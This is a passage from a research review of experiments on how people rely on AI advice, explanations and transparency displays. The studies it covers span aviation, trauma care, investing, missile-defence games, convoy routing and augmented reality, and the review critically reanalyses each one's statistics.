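Some collision-avoidance systems first show pilots what to avoid and later tell them which manoeuvre to make. Smith, Rorie and colleagues (2023), in *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, tested one with 12 helicopter pilots in a simulator. About 90 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, the system marks headings and vertical speeds to avoid, and the pilot decides whether and how to manoeuvre. If the danger remains about 30 seconds before that point, the system commands a specific manoeuvre, such as a climb or a left turn, and the pilot has five seconds to comply.

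The pilots responded to the commands within five seconds, and there were no near mid-air collisions. Whether the pilot or the aircraft carried out the command made no measurable difference. When so little time is left, as in a stall, there is little reason to ask a pilot to weigh several options.

Monk and Roberts's *Maintain and Regain Well Clear* reports a later experiment with ten pilots on the ground, in which offering a choice of headings also made little difference once the situation had become urgent. When a pilot could no longer avoid losing well clear, one display showed a range of headings or altitudes that would restore it, and another showed only an arrow for the direction. Pilots responded in just over nine seconds with either display. Losses of well clear were somewhat less severe with the range, but the difference was not significant. Pilots followed the guidance in 359 of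 365 cases (98%), which is reassuring if the guidance is right but would be dangerous if it were wrong.

Helicopter pilots were less compliant. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, their most common reasons for departing from a command included being too close to the ground to keep descending and feeling that they had already turned far enough. Rorie, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Helicopter Pilots’ Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*, also found incomplete compliance among six pilots who each flew 60 encounters in a moving simulator. Pilots failed to comply fully with 10% to 18% of commands in most conditions, and with 40% when they were hovering and using a version of the system that could command a descent at low altitude.

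Even with a five-second deadline, people do not always obey a command blindly. This is probably because the helicopter pilots could see the ground and judge for themselves whether a descent was safe. A drone pilot would find it much harder to recognize a wrong instruction to turn left, because the only information to check it against may be the same sensor data that misled the system.

Rorie and colleagues also compared commands alone with commands preceded by bands. Pilots lost well clear less often with the bands, except near the landing site. This is unsurprising because the researchers had trained pilots without bands to wait for a command when cruising or hovering, while pilots with bands could act earlier. The comparison supports giving people guidance while they still have a choice, and keeping commands for when guidance fails. It does not show that bands are better than commands given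 at the same moment.

### Recommendations in trauma care

Avoiding an aircraft is mostly a geometry problem, and a computer can check whether a manoeuvre will work. Medical decisions are less clear-cut. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each clinician judged 12 cases based on real patients. In each case, a recorded voice reported the findings for about 90 seconds, and the clinician had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it ended.

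In three cases, the clinicians had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal values. In the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made 25% of its recommendations wrong. Excluding one participant who had technical problems left 816 decisions.

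Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI (*p* = 0.01). With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, which was not a significant difference (*p* = 0.33). The confidence interval for that estimate (0.79 to 1.98) means the true benefit could be zero or as large as the one with recommendations. There were also only half as many decisions with information alone, which made a benefit harder to detect. The direct comparison between the two AI displays was not significant either (odds ratio 1.44, *p* = 0.15), so these results don't establish that adding recommendations made the difference.

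A bigger problem for the recommendations is that clinicians usually chose their answers before the recommendations appeared. In 134 of the 408 decisions that included a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. In another 194, the clinician had already chosen an answer and did not change it. Clinicians chose their final answer after the recommendation appeared in only about one in five decisions.

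Most of the advantage of recommendations over information alone was present before the voice finished its report, while the two displays were still identical. Among final answers that clinicians chose during the report, 64% were correct in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information alone. Some of this gap arises because clinicians later changed a few early wrong answers, which excluded them from the count, but including them would lower the 64% by only about two points. Among final answers chosen after the report, the rates were 68% and 65%. Chance differences between the groups of decisions may therefore explain much of the apparent benefit of recommending.

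The clinicians rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation. Of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, clinicians finished 31 before it appeared. In another 31, the clinician had already chosen the right answer when the recommendation appeared, and switched away from that answer only twice. In six more decisions, the clinician's first answer matched the wrong recommendation, though some of these answers might have been wrong anyway.

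Ignoring good advice was more common. In 66 decisions, clinicians chose a wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, but they switched to the right answer in only 15 of those decisions. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations altogether, some because they knew nothing about how the system had been trained. Others found a conflicting recommendation useful because it made them reconsider.

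This is some reassurance that recommendations won't override expert judgement, but most of these experts had made up their minds before they saw one. They might have followed a wrong recommendation more often if they had seen it before deciding. An earlier recommendation could also change more decisions and save more time. But as Mastrianni and colleagues point out, the system would have less information about the patient, so it might be wrong more often.

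## The case for supporting a person's reasoning before giving any recommendation

Most clinicians in the trauma-care experiment had chosen a treatment before the recommendation appeared, and they usually kept to that treatment. Some researchers think the timing of a recommendation matters more than the choice between explanation and advice. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, distinguish backward reasoning, in which a person starts from a recommendation and checks whether the facts support it, from forward reasoning, in which a person starts from the facts and works toward their own conclusion.

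Backward reasoning has two drawbacks on this view. People may fix on the recommended option and never consider the others, or forget factors that the system left out. Checking a recommendation is also extra work, and harder decisions take more work to check. Pilots whom Zhang interviewed said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected having to review every recommendation. The proposed remedy is to help people earlier, while they are still working out what to do. The system can still give a recommendation once the person has done some thinking.

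### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) illustrates the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then the reasons for it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

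Miller calls software that works like Prudence "evaluative AI". His example is a screen for diagnosing a skin lesion that might be any of seven conditions. The software highlights the three most likely, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can examine the other conditions the same way. An ordinary explanation would cover only why the AI's own answer is right and the others are wrong. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes working software of this kind for images of skin lesions.

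Miller is willing to let people form an early hunch. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Evaluative AI is meant to make it easier to look for evidence against a hunch. Miller concedes that people might ignore this evidence, as they often ignore explanations, and that weighing several options takes more effort than reading one recommendation. He recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions where there is time to explore, which would exclude collision avoidance.

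A simpler way to make people reason forward is to keep the explanation and remove the recommendation. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments on whether people learn from an AI's help as well as make better decisions with it. In the third, participants saw an explanation but had to reach the decision themselves. They decided more accurately and also learned about the subject. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that they learned because they had to think about the explanation to reach an answer. People may not do this when they see a recommendation alongside the explanation.

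Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared both ideas with an ordinary recommendation. They asked 302 people to judge whether the price of a house was low, medium or high from six features, such as its age and location. The AI's evidence came from a measure called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | price class) / P(feature | any other class) ].

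Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace and 30% of the others do. A fireplace is then twice as likely in a high-priced house, so its weight, the logarithm of that ratio, is positive and the fireplace counts as evidence for "high". If the two percentages were equal, the weight would be zero.

One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence with the answer hidden. The third saw the evidence for all three price classes and no answer. Everyone judged 12 houses, and the AI was wrong about six of them.

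| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence for all three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Difference | 8.3 points | 4.5 points | 22.3 points |

Hiding the answer lowered agreement with both right and wrong AI answers by about 20 points, so these participants relied on the AI less but were no better at telling when it was right. Showing the evidence for every class lowered agreement with wrong answers by just as much, but agreement with right ones by only about seven points, so participants' judgement improved. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better, and all three groups took about 18 minutes.

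The hidden-answer result seems to conflict with Gajos and Mamykina's. Le and colleagues think the explanations in the earlier work pointed more directly to an answer. In the house task, participants saw a list of positive and negative evidence without knowing which price it was evidence for, so many ignored it and relied on the house's features instead.

Even showing people the evidence for all three classes does not always protect them from the AI's mistakes. The AI predicted the class with the most total evidence, so a participant who added up the evidence would reach the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. In a follow-up, 95 people explained their choices. The evidence for one house pointed strongly to "medium" when the correct answer was "high", and everyone who saw the evidence for all three classes chose "medium".

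The AI was also wrong unusually often. People shown all the evidence instead of a recommendation gave 6.6 fewer right answers per 100 houses that the AI got right, and made at most 20.6 fewer mistakes per 100 that it got wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, they would make more correct decisions with the recommendation once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time.

### An airport table for normal flight and emergencies

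Sometimes the hard part of a decision is gathering information rather than weighing options. When an airliner cannot reach its destination, for example, pilots have to choose another airport, and their main difficulty is collecting the weather, runway and fuel information from separate sources. Zhang and Reicherts argue for what they call process-oriented support, in which an AI finds the hard part of a task and helps with it. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built a version for these diversions and named it continuous support because it is on the screen throughout the flight.

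The screen has a map and a table of nearby airports, whose columns include the runway, the weather, the flying time and the fuel remaining on arrival. During normal flight, the system marks possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. If something goes wrong, the pilot selects the type of emergency and the marks change accordingly. A crosswind of 16 knots may not matter in normal flight but could be critical after an engine failure, so the system then highlights it and adds a black border to show that the mark is new. The airports stay in order of flying time unless the pilot re-sorts them, and the system never picks one.

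Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of the screen, with eight professional pilots using each in a flight simulator.

| Version | During normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no table | plain table |
| Recommendations | no table | table ranked by the system, with up to three airports recommended |
| Continuous support | table with general warnings | table with warnings suited to the emergency |
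| Both | table with general warnings | ranked table with recommendations |

Each pilot faced three situations: an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the sea north of Tenerife, and the closure of Hamburg airport about an hour before landing there.

After the engine failure, pilots decided faster with any of the AI versions than with the plain table. Recommendations saved 85 seconds on average (*p* = 0.066), continuous support 99 seconds (*p* = 0.025) and the two together 119 seconds (*p* = 0.006). Surprisingly, recommendations alone were no faster than continuous support, even though the system had already chosen an airport. Results from the heart attack scenario may explain this. Many pilots with both kinds of help had already settled on Casablanca in case they needed to land urgently, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots with recommendations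 alone got the same suggestion but had to check it from scratch and took 82 seconds longer, though the evidence for that difference is weak (*p* = 0.073). Timing also began only when the pilot turned to the table in the emergency, so it excludes earlier planning, which is reasonable if pilots have time to spare in normal flight. When Hamburg closed, pilots were not in a hurry, and decision times did not differ between versions.

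The Hamburg closure also tested what happens when the AI is wrong. The system recommended Hanover, which looked good in every column of the table, but it did not account for traffic from other Hamburg flights diverting there. One of the eight pilots with the plain table chose Hanover without considering the traffic. Six of the eight with recommendations did so, as did four with continuous support and three with both.

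Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was significant (*p* = 0.02). Zhang and Reicherts later wrote that continuous support led to less over-reliance than recommendations did, but the difference, six pilots against four, is far too small to establish that (*p* = 0.30 by the same one-sided test). Each pilot also made only one decision in which the AI was wrong. The pilots' reasoning gives the idea a little more support. Only two pilots with recommendations avoided Hanover because of the traffic, and both had initially put the recommendations aside to think for themselves.

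Continuous support influenced pilots too. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. Pilots with the plain table barely mentioned that the runway was wet. Highlighting a fact involves judging its importance, so an early display can push people toward a choice without recommending one.

The benefits of thinking ahead were also easy to disrupt. The aircraft moved during the several minutes it took to deal with the engine failure, so the pilots had to reorient themselves. Most had prepared for an emergency that required landing quickly, so their plans did not apply to the Hamburg closure.

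### Feedback on a person's own plan

An LLM can respond to reasoning that people write in their own words. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this ability in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* to compare two assistants, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio of funds for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell when participants pressed a button. ExtendAI asked participants to write out their plan and reasons, then added comments to the text about matters such as risk and diversification. Everyone used both assistants, in different rounds.

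Reicherts and colleagues report slightly better outcomes with ExtendAI, but the evidence is weak. Portfolios gained an average of 3.0 countries with ExtendAI and 2.3 with RecommendAI, and the gains varied widely between people. The balance across industries improved slightly more with RecommendAI. The researchers did no significance tests because the study was exploratory. ExtendAI also took about twice as long (17.5 minutes against 8.6), and participants were almost evenly split on which they preferred.

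According to the interviews, ExtendAI's comments helped most when people had a rough idea but were still unsure of it. People with a full plan tended to dismiss the comments, and one admitted to treating useful information as "noise" because they believed strongly in their plan. RecommendAI, by contrast, gave people fresh ideas, but some followed them without much thought. Zhang and Reicherts conclude that support is best given while a person's ideas are still forming, though designers may find that moment hard to identify.

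The portfolio study could not count over-reliance in the usual way because no portfolio was simply right or wrong. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that accepting or rejecting an answer is too narrow a description of how people use AI. They had 25 physicians think aloud about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while looking at information such as unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done, or a recommended plan. Some of this information led physicians to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions. This shows how a display can affect someone's reasoning, but designers still need to know whether it leads to better decisions.

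### Making people decide first, or wait

A display can also make people think by delaying its advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. Miller considers this better than ordinary recommendations, but says the AI is still giving a recommendation, only later. While people wait, they get no help with the options the AI didn't choose.

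*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's advice with 199 participants. People had to ask for the advice, decide before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Delaying the advice reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and explanation straight away. Participants liked the delays less, and the delays helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. According to Miller, they made no significant difference to overall performance.

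Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026), on the roles LLMs play in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

If forcing only makes people more sceptical, they will reject right advice as well as wrong. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, using pairs of photographs that showed either the same man or two different men. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 people saw its advice automatically for half the pairs and had to ask for it for the rest, which they did only 27% of the time. Having to ask made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right (*p* = 0.049) and perhaps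 more accurate when it was wrong, though that difference was not significant. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

This is what we would expect if forcing lowers reliance of every kind. It is also a bad tradeoff here, because the AI's right predictions outnumbered its wrong ones by about 12 to one.

In another experiment, 86 people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their minds. Kokje and colleagues compared this with showing the advice from the start.

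| Share of all decisions | Advice from the start | Decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected a right prediction | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Person agreed with a wrong prediction | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| Correct | 92.30% | 93.17% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The totals in this experiment suggest the opposite. The researchers reported only 0.9% over-reliance when people decided first because they counted only cases in which the advice appeared. In another 1.92% of decisions, the person independently made the same mistake as the AI, and because the two agreed, the screen showed no warning. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant.

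The higher rate of rejecting right advice also partly reflects which cases were counted. People who decided first rejected 41% of the right advice they saw, but they saw it only when their first answer was wrong, so these were the pairs they found hardest. Comparing their first and final answers is more informative. Seeing the AI disagree raised their accuracy from 89% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 74% to 62% when the AI was wrong. People who decided first still gave up some correct answers, and they kept about two in five of the mistakes that the AI could have corrected.

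## Whether showing an agent's perception and plans improves reliance on it

Changing when people see an agent's answer does little to help them judge whether the answer is right. A display might help more if it showed what the agent has perceived and what it plans to do next, so that people could catch a mistake in either.

Some early attempts were for game-playing agents. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) coloured the parts of the screen that most affected an agent's choice of move. These pictures, called saliency maps, can show that an agent is responding to the ball, but the viewer still has to work out whether its next move is good.

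Daronnat and colleagues' missile-defence game comes closer to testing reliance, because players worked alongside an agent that made mistakes. Its main result, that descriptive overlays worked better than prescriptive ones, doesn't hold up well when the overlays are grouped by what they actually showed.

### Six overlays without the aiming agent

Each player took part in four sessions: alone, with the aiming agent, with an overlay, and with both. Daronnat (2021), in *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis, gives the fuller results. A session had an easy level with 54 missiles and a hard one with 67, each lasting two minutes. The scores were

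recall = threatening missiles hit / all threatening missiles

precision = threatening missiles hit / all missiles hit

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A player who shoots at everything may have high recall but will have poor precision. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

The claim that descriptive overlays work better is based on the sessions in which players had an overlay but no aiming agent. The table compares players' scores in those sessions with their scores when they had no help.

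| Overlay | What it shows | Original label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile paths | the situation | descriptive | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Threat shapes | the agent's perception | prescriptive | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Lines between targets | the agent's plan | prescriptive | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| Priority numbers | advice | descriptive | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
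| Red squares sized by priority | mostly advice | prescriptive | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Performance graph | how the team is doing | descriptive | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

The two best descriptive overlays were the missile paths and the priority numbers, but the numbers were really advice because they recommended an order of targets. The red squares also recommended an order, and they raised F1 about as much. If the numbers are counted as advice, advice helped players roughly as much as information about the situation did. Only the two overlays that showed the agent's perception and plan lowered F1.

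Daronnat and colleagues also contradict themselves about their result. They begin their discussion by saying that prescriptive explanations gave better overall support, but argue the opposite a page later and in the abstract. Daronnat had predicted that prescriptive overlays would do better because they take less time to process, but acknowledges never checking whether players saw the overlays as descriptive or prescriptive. The thesis calls the missile paths prescriptive at one point.

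The threat shapes may have produced a poor result because the group that saw them had little room to improve. Subtracting each group's change from its score shows that this group already had a precision of about 0.93 when playing without help, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for the other groups. The priority-number group rose from about 0.85 to 0.90, but still scored lower than the threat-shape group's 0.92.

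The evidence that the plan overlay failed is more convincing. Players who had it did significantly worse on recall than players with any other overlay except the threat shapes. But the aiming agent was switched off, so only the player was carrying out the plan. The lines were in effect a suggested shooting order, and their failure is evidence against giving advice that way. It is little evidence of whether people rely better on an agent when they can see its plan.

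### The same overlays with the agent aiming

Only the sessions with both an overlay and the aiming agent can show whether an overlay improves reliance on the agent. The bottom row of the table below gives the range of scores for the same players when they had the agent but no overlay. Daronnat reports those scores as averages for pairs of groups, one pair for each SAT level. Control time, which is time spent steering manually, is apparently in seconds per two-minute level, and trust is rated out of seven.

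| Overlay | Precision | Recall | Control time | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile paths | 0.82 | 0.84 | 22.7 | 4.67 |
| Threat shapes | 0.83 | 0.85 | 23.8 | 3.88 |
| Lines between targets | 0.80 | 0.84 | 16.7 | 5.07 |
| Priority numbers | 0.80 | 0.88 | 19.6 | 4.45 |
| Red squares | 0.80 | 0.88 | 23.8 | 4.87 |
| Performance graph | 0.79 | 0.87 | 16.7 | 4.85 |
| Agent but no overlay | 0.79–0.82 | 0.85–0.87 | 17.0–22.4 | 4.46–4.90 |

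The agent affected performance a lot, but the overlays made very little difference. Without help, the pairs of groups averaged 0.65 to 0.71 on recall and 0.83 to 0.89 on precision. With the agent, they hit many more of the threats but also more of the harmless missiles, presumably because they fired at some that the agent had targeted by mistake.

None of the overlays prevented this drop in precision, which is the closest the results come to measuring over-reliance. The missile paths were the most likely to prevent it, because they let players see when a missile was going to miss the cities. But players' precision was still 0.04 lower with the agent and the paths than when they played alone. With the agent and no overlay, it had been 0.05 lower across the pair of groups that included these players.

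Threat shapes again did worst in the statistical tests, as precision fell by 0.10, significantly more than with any other overlay. But that group started with unusually high precision, and in absolute terms its precision was still the best of the six.

The differences in reliance are doubtful for a similar reason. Players steered for 16.7 seconds with the plan overlay and 22.7 seconds with the missile paths, a significant difference (*p* = 0.0015). Seeing the plan may not be why people left more to the agent. The two groups that later saw the plan or the performance graph had already averaged 17.0 seconds of steering when they had the agent but no overlay, so they were probably inclined to leave the aiming to it anyway.

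The missile paths and red squares may have made players steer for longer. Players in those two groups steered for 19.6 seconds on average without an overlay and about 23 with one, but their F1 score stayed at 0.83, so the extra steering did not improve their results.

Trust changed more than performance did. Players' trust ratings rose by 0.38 with the plan overlay and fell by 0.52 with threat shapes, compared with their ratings for the agent alone, and the difference between these changes was significant (*p* = 0.004). Daronnat and colleagues report this correctly in their results but reverse it in their discussion. They also write in their abstract that the SAT Level 2 overlays, the paths and the squares, increased trust, but that finding comes from the sessions without an aiming agent, where players could rate only the overlay. When the agent was aiming, trust fell slightly with both.

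The plan overlay seemed to make the agent easier to predict. Players gave an average rating of 4.67 to the statement "I know what the agent is going to do next", compared with 3.87 for that pair of groups with the agent alone. Players felt they understood the agent better and trusted it more, but they played no better. Similarly, in a 2025 experiment, people thought the collaboration was better when an agent shared its beliefs about its teammates' goals, but performance did not improve.

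Daronnat concludes in the thesis that the overlays brought no significant benefit on any measure, and that the differences were even smaller when the aiming agent was present. This is a fairer summary than the published abstract. The finding might not apply to slower work, because a player who noticed a mistake in the overlay had very little time to respond.

### Reasons for changing a convoy's route

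Agents that plan routes or missions leave people more time to think. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) studied people who managed several uncrewed vehicles with an agent's help. Daronnat and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that transparency improves performance and trust. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2015 publication by Mercado's team as finding that people did not take longer to respond or have a higher workload.

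Wright and colleagues then ran two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory, with 60 people in each. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from a commander. Icons on a map marked possible dangers, such as a bomb or dense fog. The commander told participants by message whether a danger was real or had cleared.

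An agent called RoboLeader recommended a route change six times in each of three missions. Of its 18 recommendations, 12 were right and six were wrong. The simulation paused while the participant decided whether to accept each one.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions of RoboLeader's messages. The first gave only a recommendation. The second added the reason, such as a possible bomb on the route. The third also gave the number of hours since RoboLeader had received that information. All participants received advice, so the experiment tested the effect of adding the agent's reasoning to it.

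In Experiment 1, the map showed dangers only on the current route. In Experiment 2, it also showed dangers on the suggested route, and the longer messages listed every danger and the weight RoboLeader had given it.

| | Recommendation only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
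| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

The first experiment is good evidence for showing an agent's reasoning. Showing the reason cut over-reliance from 54% of wrong recommendations to 19% (*p* = 0.001), while under-reliance barely changed. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations grew from 39 to 72 percentage points. In the used-car study, the fuller display widened this gap by only about one point.

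A few people account for much of the difference. Eight of the 60 participants accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of those eight had seen no reasons. Of the 17 who accepted none, 15 had seen reasons. Participants who saw reasons made only 1.6 more correct decisions out of 18 on average, which narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.053). The gain was small because right recommendations were twice as common as wrong ones, and people already accepted nearly all of the right ones.

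RoboLeader's reasons probably helped because people could check them. Participants had enough information to choose the correct route without RoboLeader, but it was spread across the map and a stream of messages, many of them meant for other units. When RoboLeader named a danger, they knew which message from the commander to compare it with. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

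The people given reasons did not score significantly better on questions about their understanding of the situation, so broader understanding is a less likely explanation.

Adding the age of the report undid much of the benefit. People accepted 44% of wrong recommendations, significantly more than with the reason alone (*p* = 0.016). Wright and colleagues think people deferred to the agent because they couldn't tell from a report's age whether the danger was still there. They warn against showing too much information. But they added only one kind of detail, so the problem may be timestamps rather than the amount of information.

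Choosing a display by its trust ratings would have meant choosing the wrong one. People who saw only the reason relied on RoboLeader best but gave it the lowest average trust score (54.4, compared with 58.6 with no reason and 61.6 with the reason and its age). Only the difference between 54.4 and 61.6 was significant. They also rated RoboLeader as significantly less usable than both other groups did. This fits Chen and colleagues' point that a display that reveals an agent's mistakes should sometimes lower trust.

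### When people can already see the situation

Showing RoboLeader's reasons made almost no difference in the second experiment. This may be because people who saw only the recommendations already rejected five of the six wrong ones, which left little over-reliance to remove. But they also rejected nearly a third of the right ones, so there was still room for improvement, and adding reasons did not lead people to accept more of those.

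Among people who saw only the recommendation, those with the fuller map accepted about two fewer wrong recommendations than those in the first experiment but rejected about three more right ones, so they made slightly fewer correct decisions overall. This comparison gives only a rough idea of the fuller map's effect. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), the dissertation behind the report, describes the same pattern. People with more information about their surroundings rejected more of the agent's recommendations, however much of its reasoning they could see.

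The fuller map protected people from wrong advice, as defenders of status displays would expect, but it also led them to overrule an agent that was usually right. This complicates the case for showing people the situation. The comparison is between separate experiments with different participants, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each experiment. It also doesn't show whether people misread the extra icons or gave them too much weight.

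### A see-through overlay and a flat map

How easily people can read a display may matter as much as what it contains. Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, gave 32 people an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the room. Participants stood in a real two-floor building and had 20 seconds to choose which of four imaginary coffee machines would get them a coffee soonest. The time for each machine was

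time in seconds = walking distance in metres + 15 × number of people in the queue.

A machine 40 metres away with one person waiting (55 seconds) is therefore a better choice than one 20 metres away with three people waiting (65 seconds).

Everyone used two displays, a flat map of the building and an "X-ray" overlay that showed the machines and queues through the walls, in their actual positions. In half the trials, an AI also marked one machine as its suggestion, without giving a reason. In every eight trials with the AI, it suggested the best machine five times, a mediocre one twice and the worst one once. A choice scored 1 for the best machine, 0.5 for a mediocre one and 0 for the worst, so the AI alone would have averaged 0.75.

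The overlay made reliance worse. Liu and colleagues had expected it to improve reliance, because people would not have to match a map to the space around them.

| | Flat map | X-ray overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without the AI | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with the AI | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Over-reliance, cases per eight trials | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Under-reliance, cases per eight trials | 0.84 | 1.63 |

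People with the overlay did better than they would have alone when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. With the map, the AI made no significant difference in either case. In interviews, 22 of the 32 said that with the map they usually made their own choice before looking at the suggestion. With the overlay, people more often started from the suggestion.

Liu and colleagues describe the problem as mainly over-reliance, based on a comparison with someone choosing at random, who would over-rely in 0.75 trials out of eight and under-rely in 4.25. Random choice is an odd standard, since nobody would design a display to match it. Compared with the map, the overlay increased both kinds of error, adding 0.69 cases of over-reliance and 0.79 of under-reliance, so people became worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

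The interviews suggest this was because the overlay made the scene vivid but hid the two facts people needed to check the AI's suggestion. Figures in a queue hid one another, so people struggled to count them, and a machine just behind a wall looked close even if the walk to it was long. Participants did make fewer mistakes with the overlay when they had to point at the machine they had chosen.

The experiment shows that showing people more of the situation can make their reliance worse if they can't read it quickly. It does not compare explanation with advice, because both displays gave the same advice and represented the same situation. The participants were new to this kind of overlay, and some said this made them rely on the AI, so practice might reduce the gap between the displays.

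### An experiment that could settle the question

The missile game study used the right kinds of overlay but had no record of how players treated the agent's mistakes. The RoboLeader study had that record but gave every participant a recommendation. A better experiment would randomly assign people to see the situation, the agent's perception, its plan, a recommendation about whether to step in, or nothing extra. The agent would act by itself unless the person stopped it, and the researchers would record how people treated its mistakes.

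The agent in such a study should make at least two kinds of mistake. It might take a harmless missile for a threat, or recognise every threat correctly but deal with them in a bad order. If explanatory displays work by exposing errors, a perception overlay should help people catch the misidentified missiles, and a plan overlay should help them catch the bad ordering. If both overlays help equally with both kinds of mistake, they are probably just making people more watchful. The recommendation would have to be based on the same faulty information as the agent's actions, since otherwise it would in effect come from a second, better agent.

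The software would record whether the person intervened before each of the agent's decisions took effect. Researchers could then report the share of wrong actions that people stopped and the share of right actions that they left alone. Everyone should first work with the agent without an overlay, so that researchers do not mistake existing differences between groups, such as the threat-shape group's high starting precision, for effects of the display. A slower version of the task would test whether the overlays failed in the missile game because players had no time to use them.

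The experiment would need to be larger than Daronnat's, but not impossibly large. Suppose players let through 50% of the agent's mistakes with one display and 40% with another. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 385 independent decisions per display. A player would meet about 24 mistakes across both levels of the missile game, but one person's decisions tend to be correlated. If the correlation were 0.2, each display would need about 90 players, three times as many as Daronnat and colleagues had.

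## Whether explaining a recommendation helps people reject wrong ones

Many agents give reasons for their recommendations, and the experiments described so far had mixed results on whether the reasons help. Reasons helped people reject RoboLeader's wrong route changes in one experiment, but did not help them reject the AI's wrong verdicts in the used-car study.

Explaining a recommendation could help people reject a wrong one if the explanation contains a flaw they notice. But almost any explanation might make advice seem better founded, leading people to accept more of it whether it is right or wrong.

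Explanations can lead people to accept more wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who had no way to check an LLM's answers accepted more of them, both right and wrong, when they could read the model's reasoning or an explanation generated afterwards. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. They worked faster with either an LLM's explanation or passages retrieved from the document. But people with the explanation relied on the AI more and missed more of its errors, while people with the passages relied on it less.

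Two accounts try to explain why reasons help in some experiments and not in others. Both start from how people check an answer.

### The effort of checking a path through a maze

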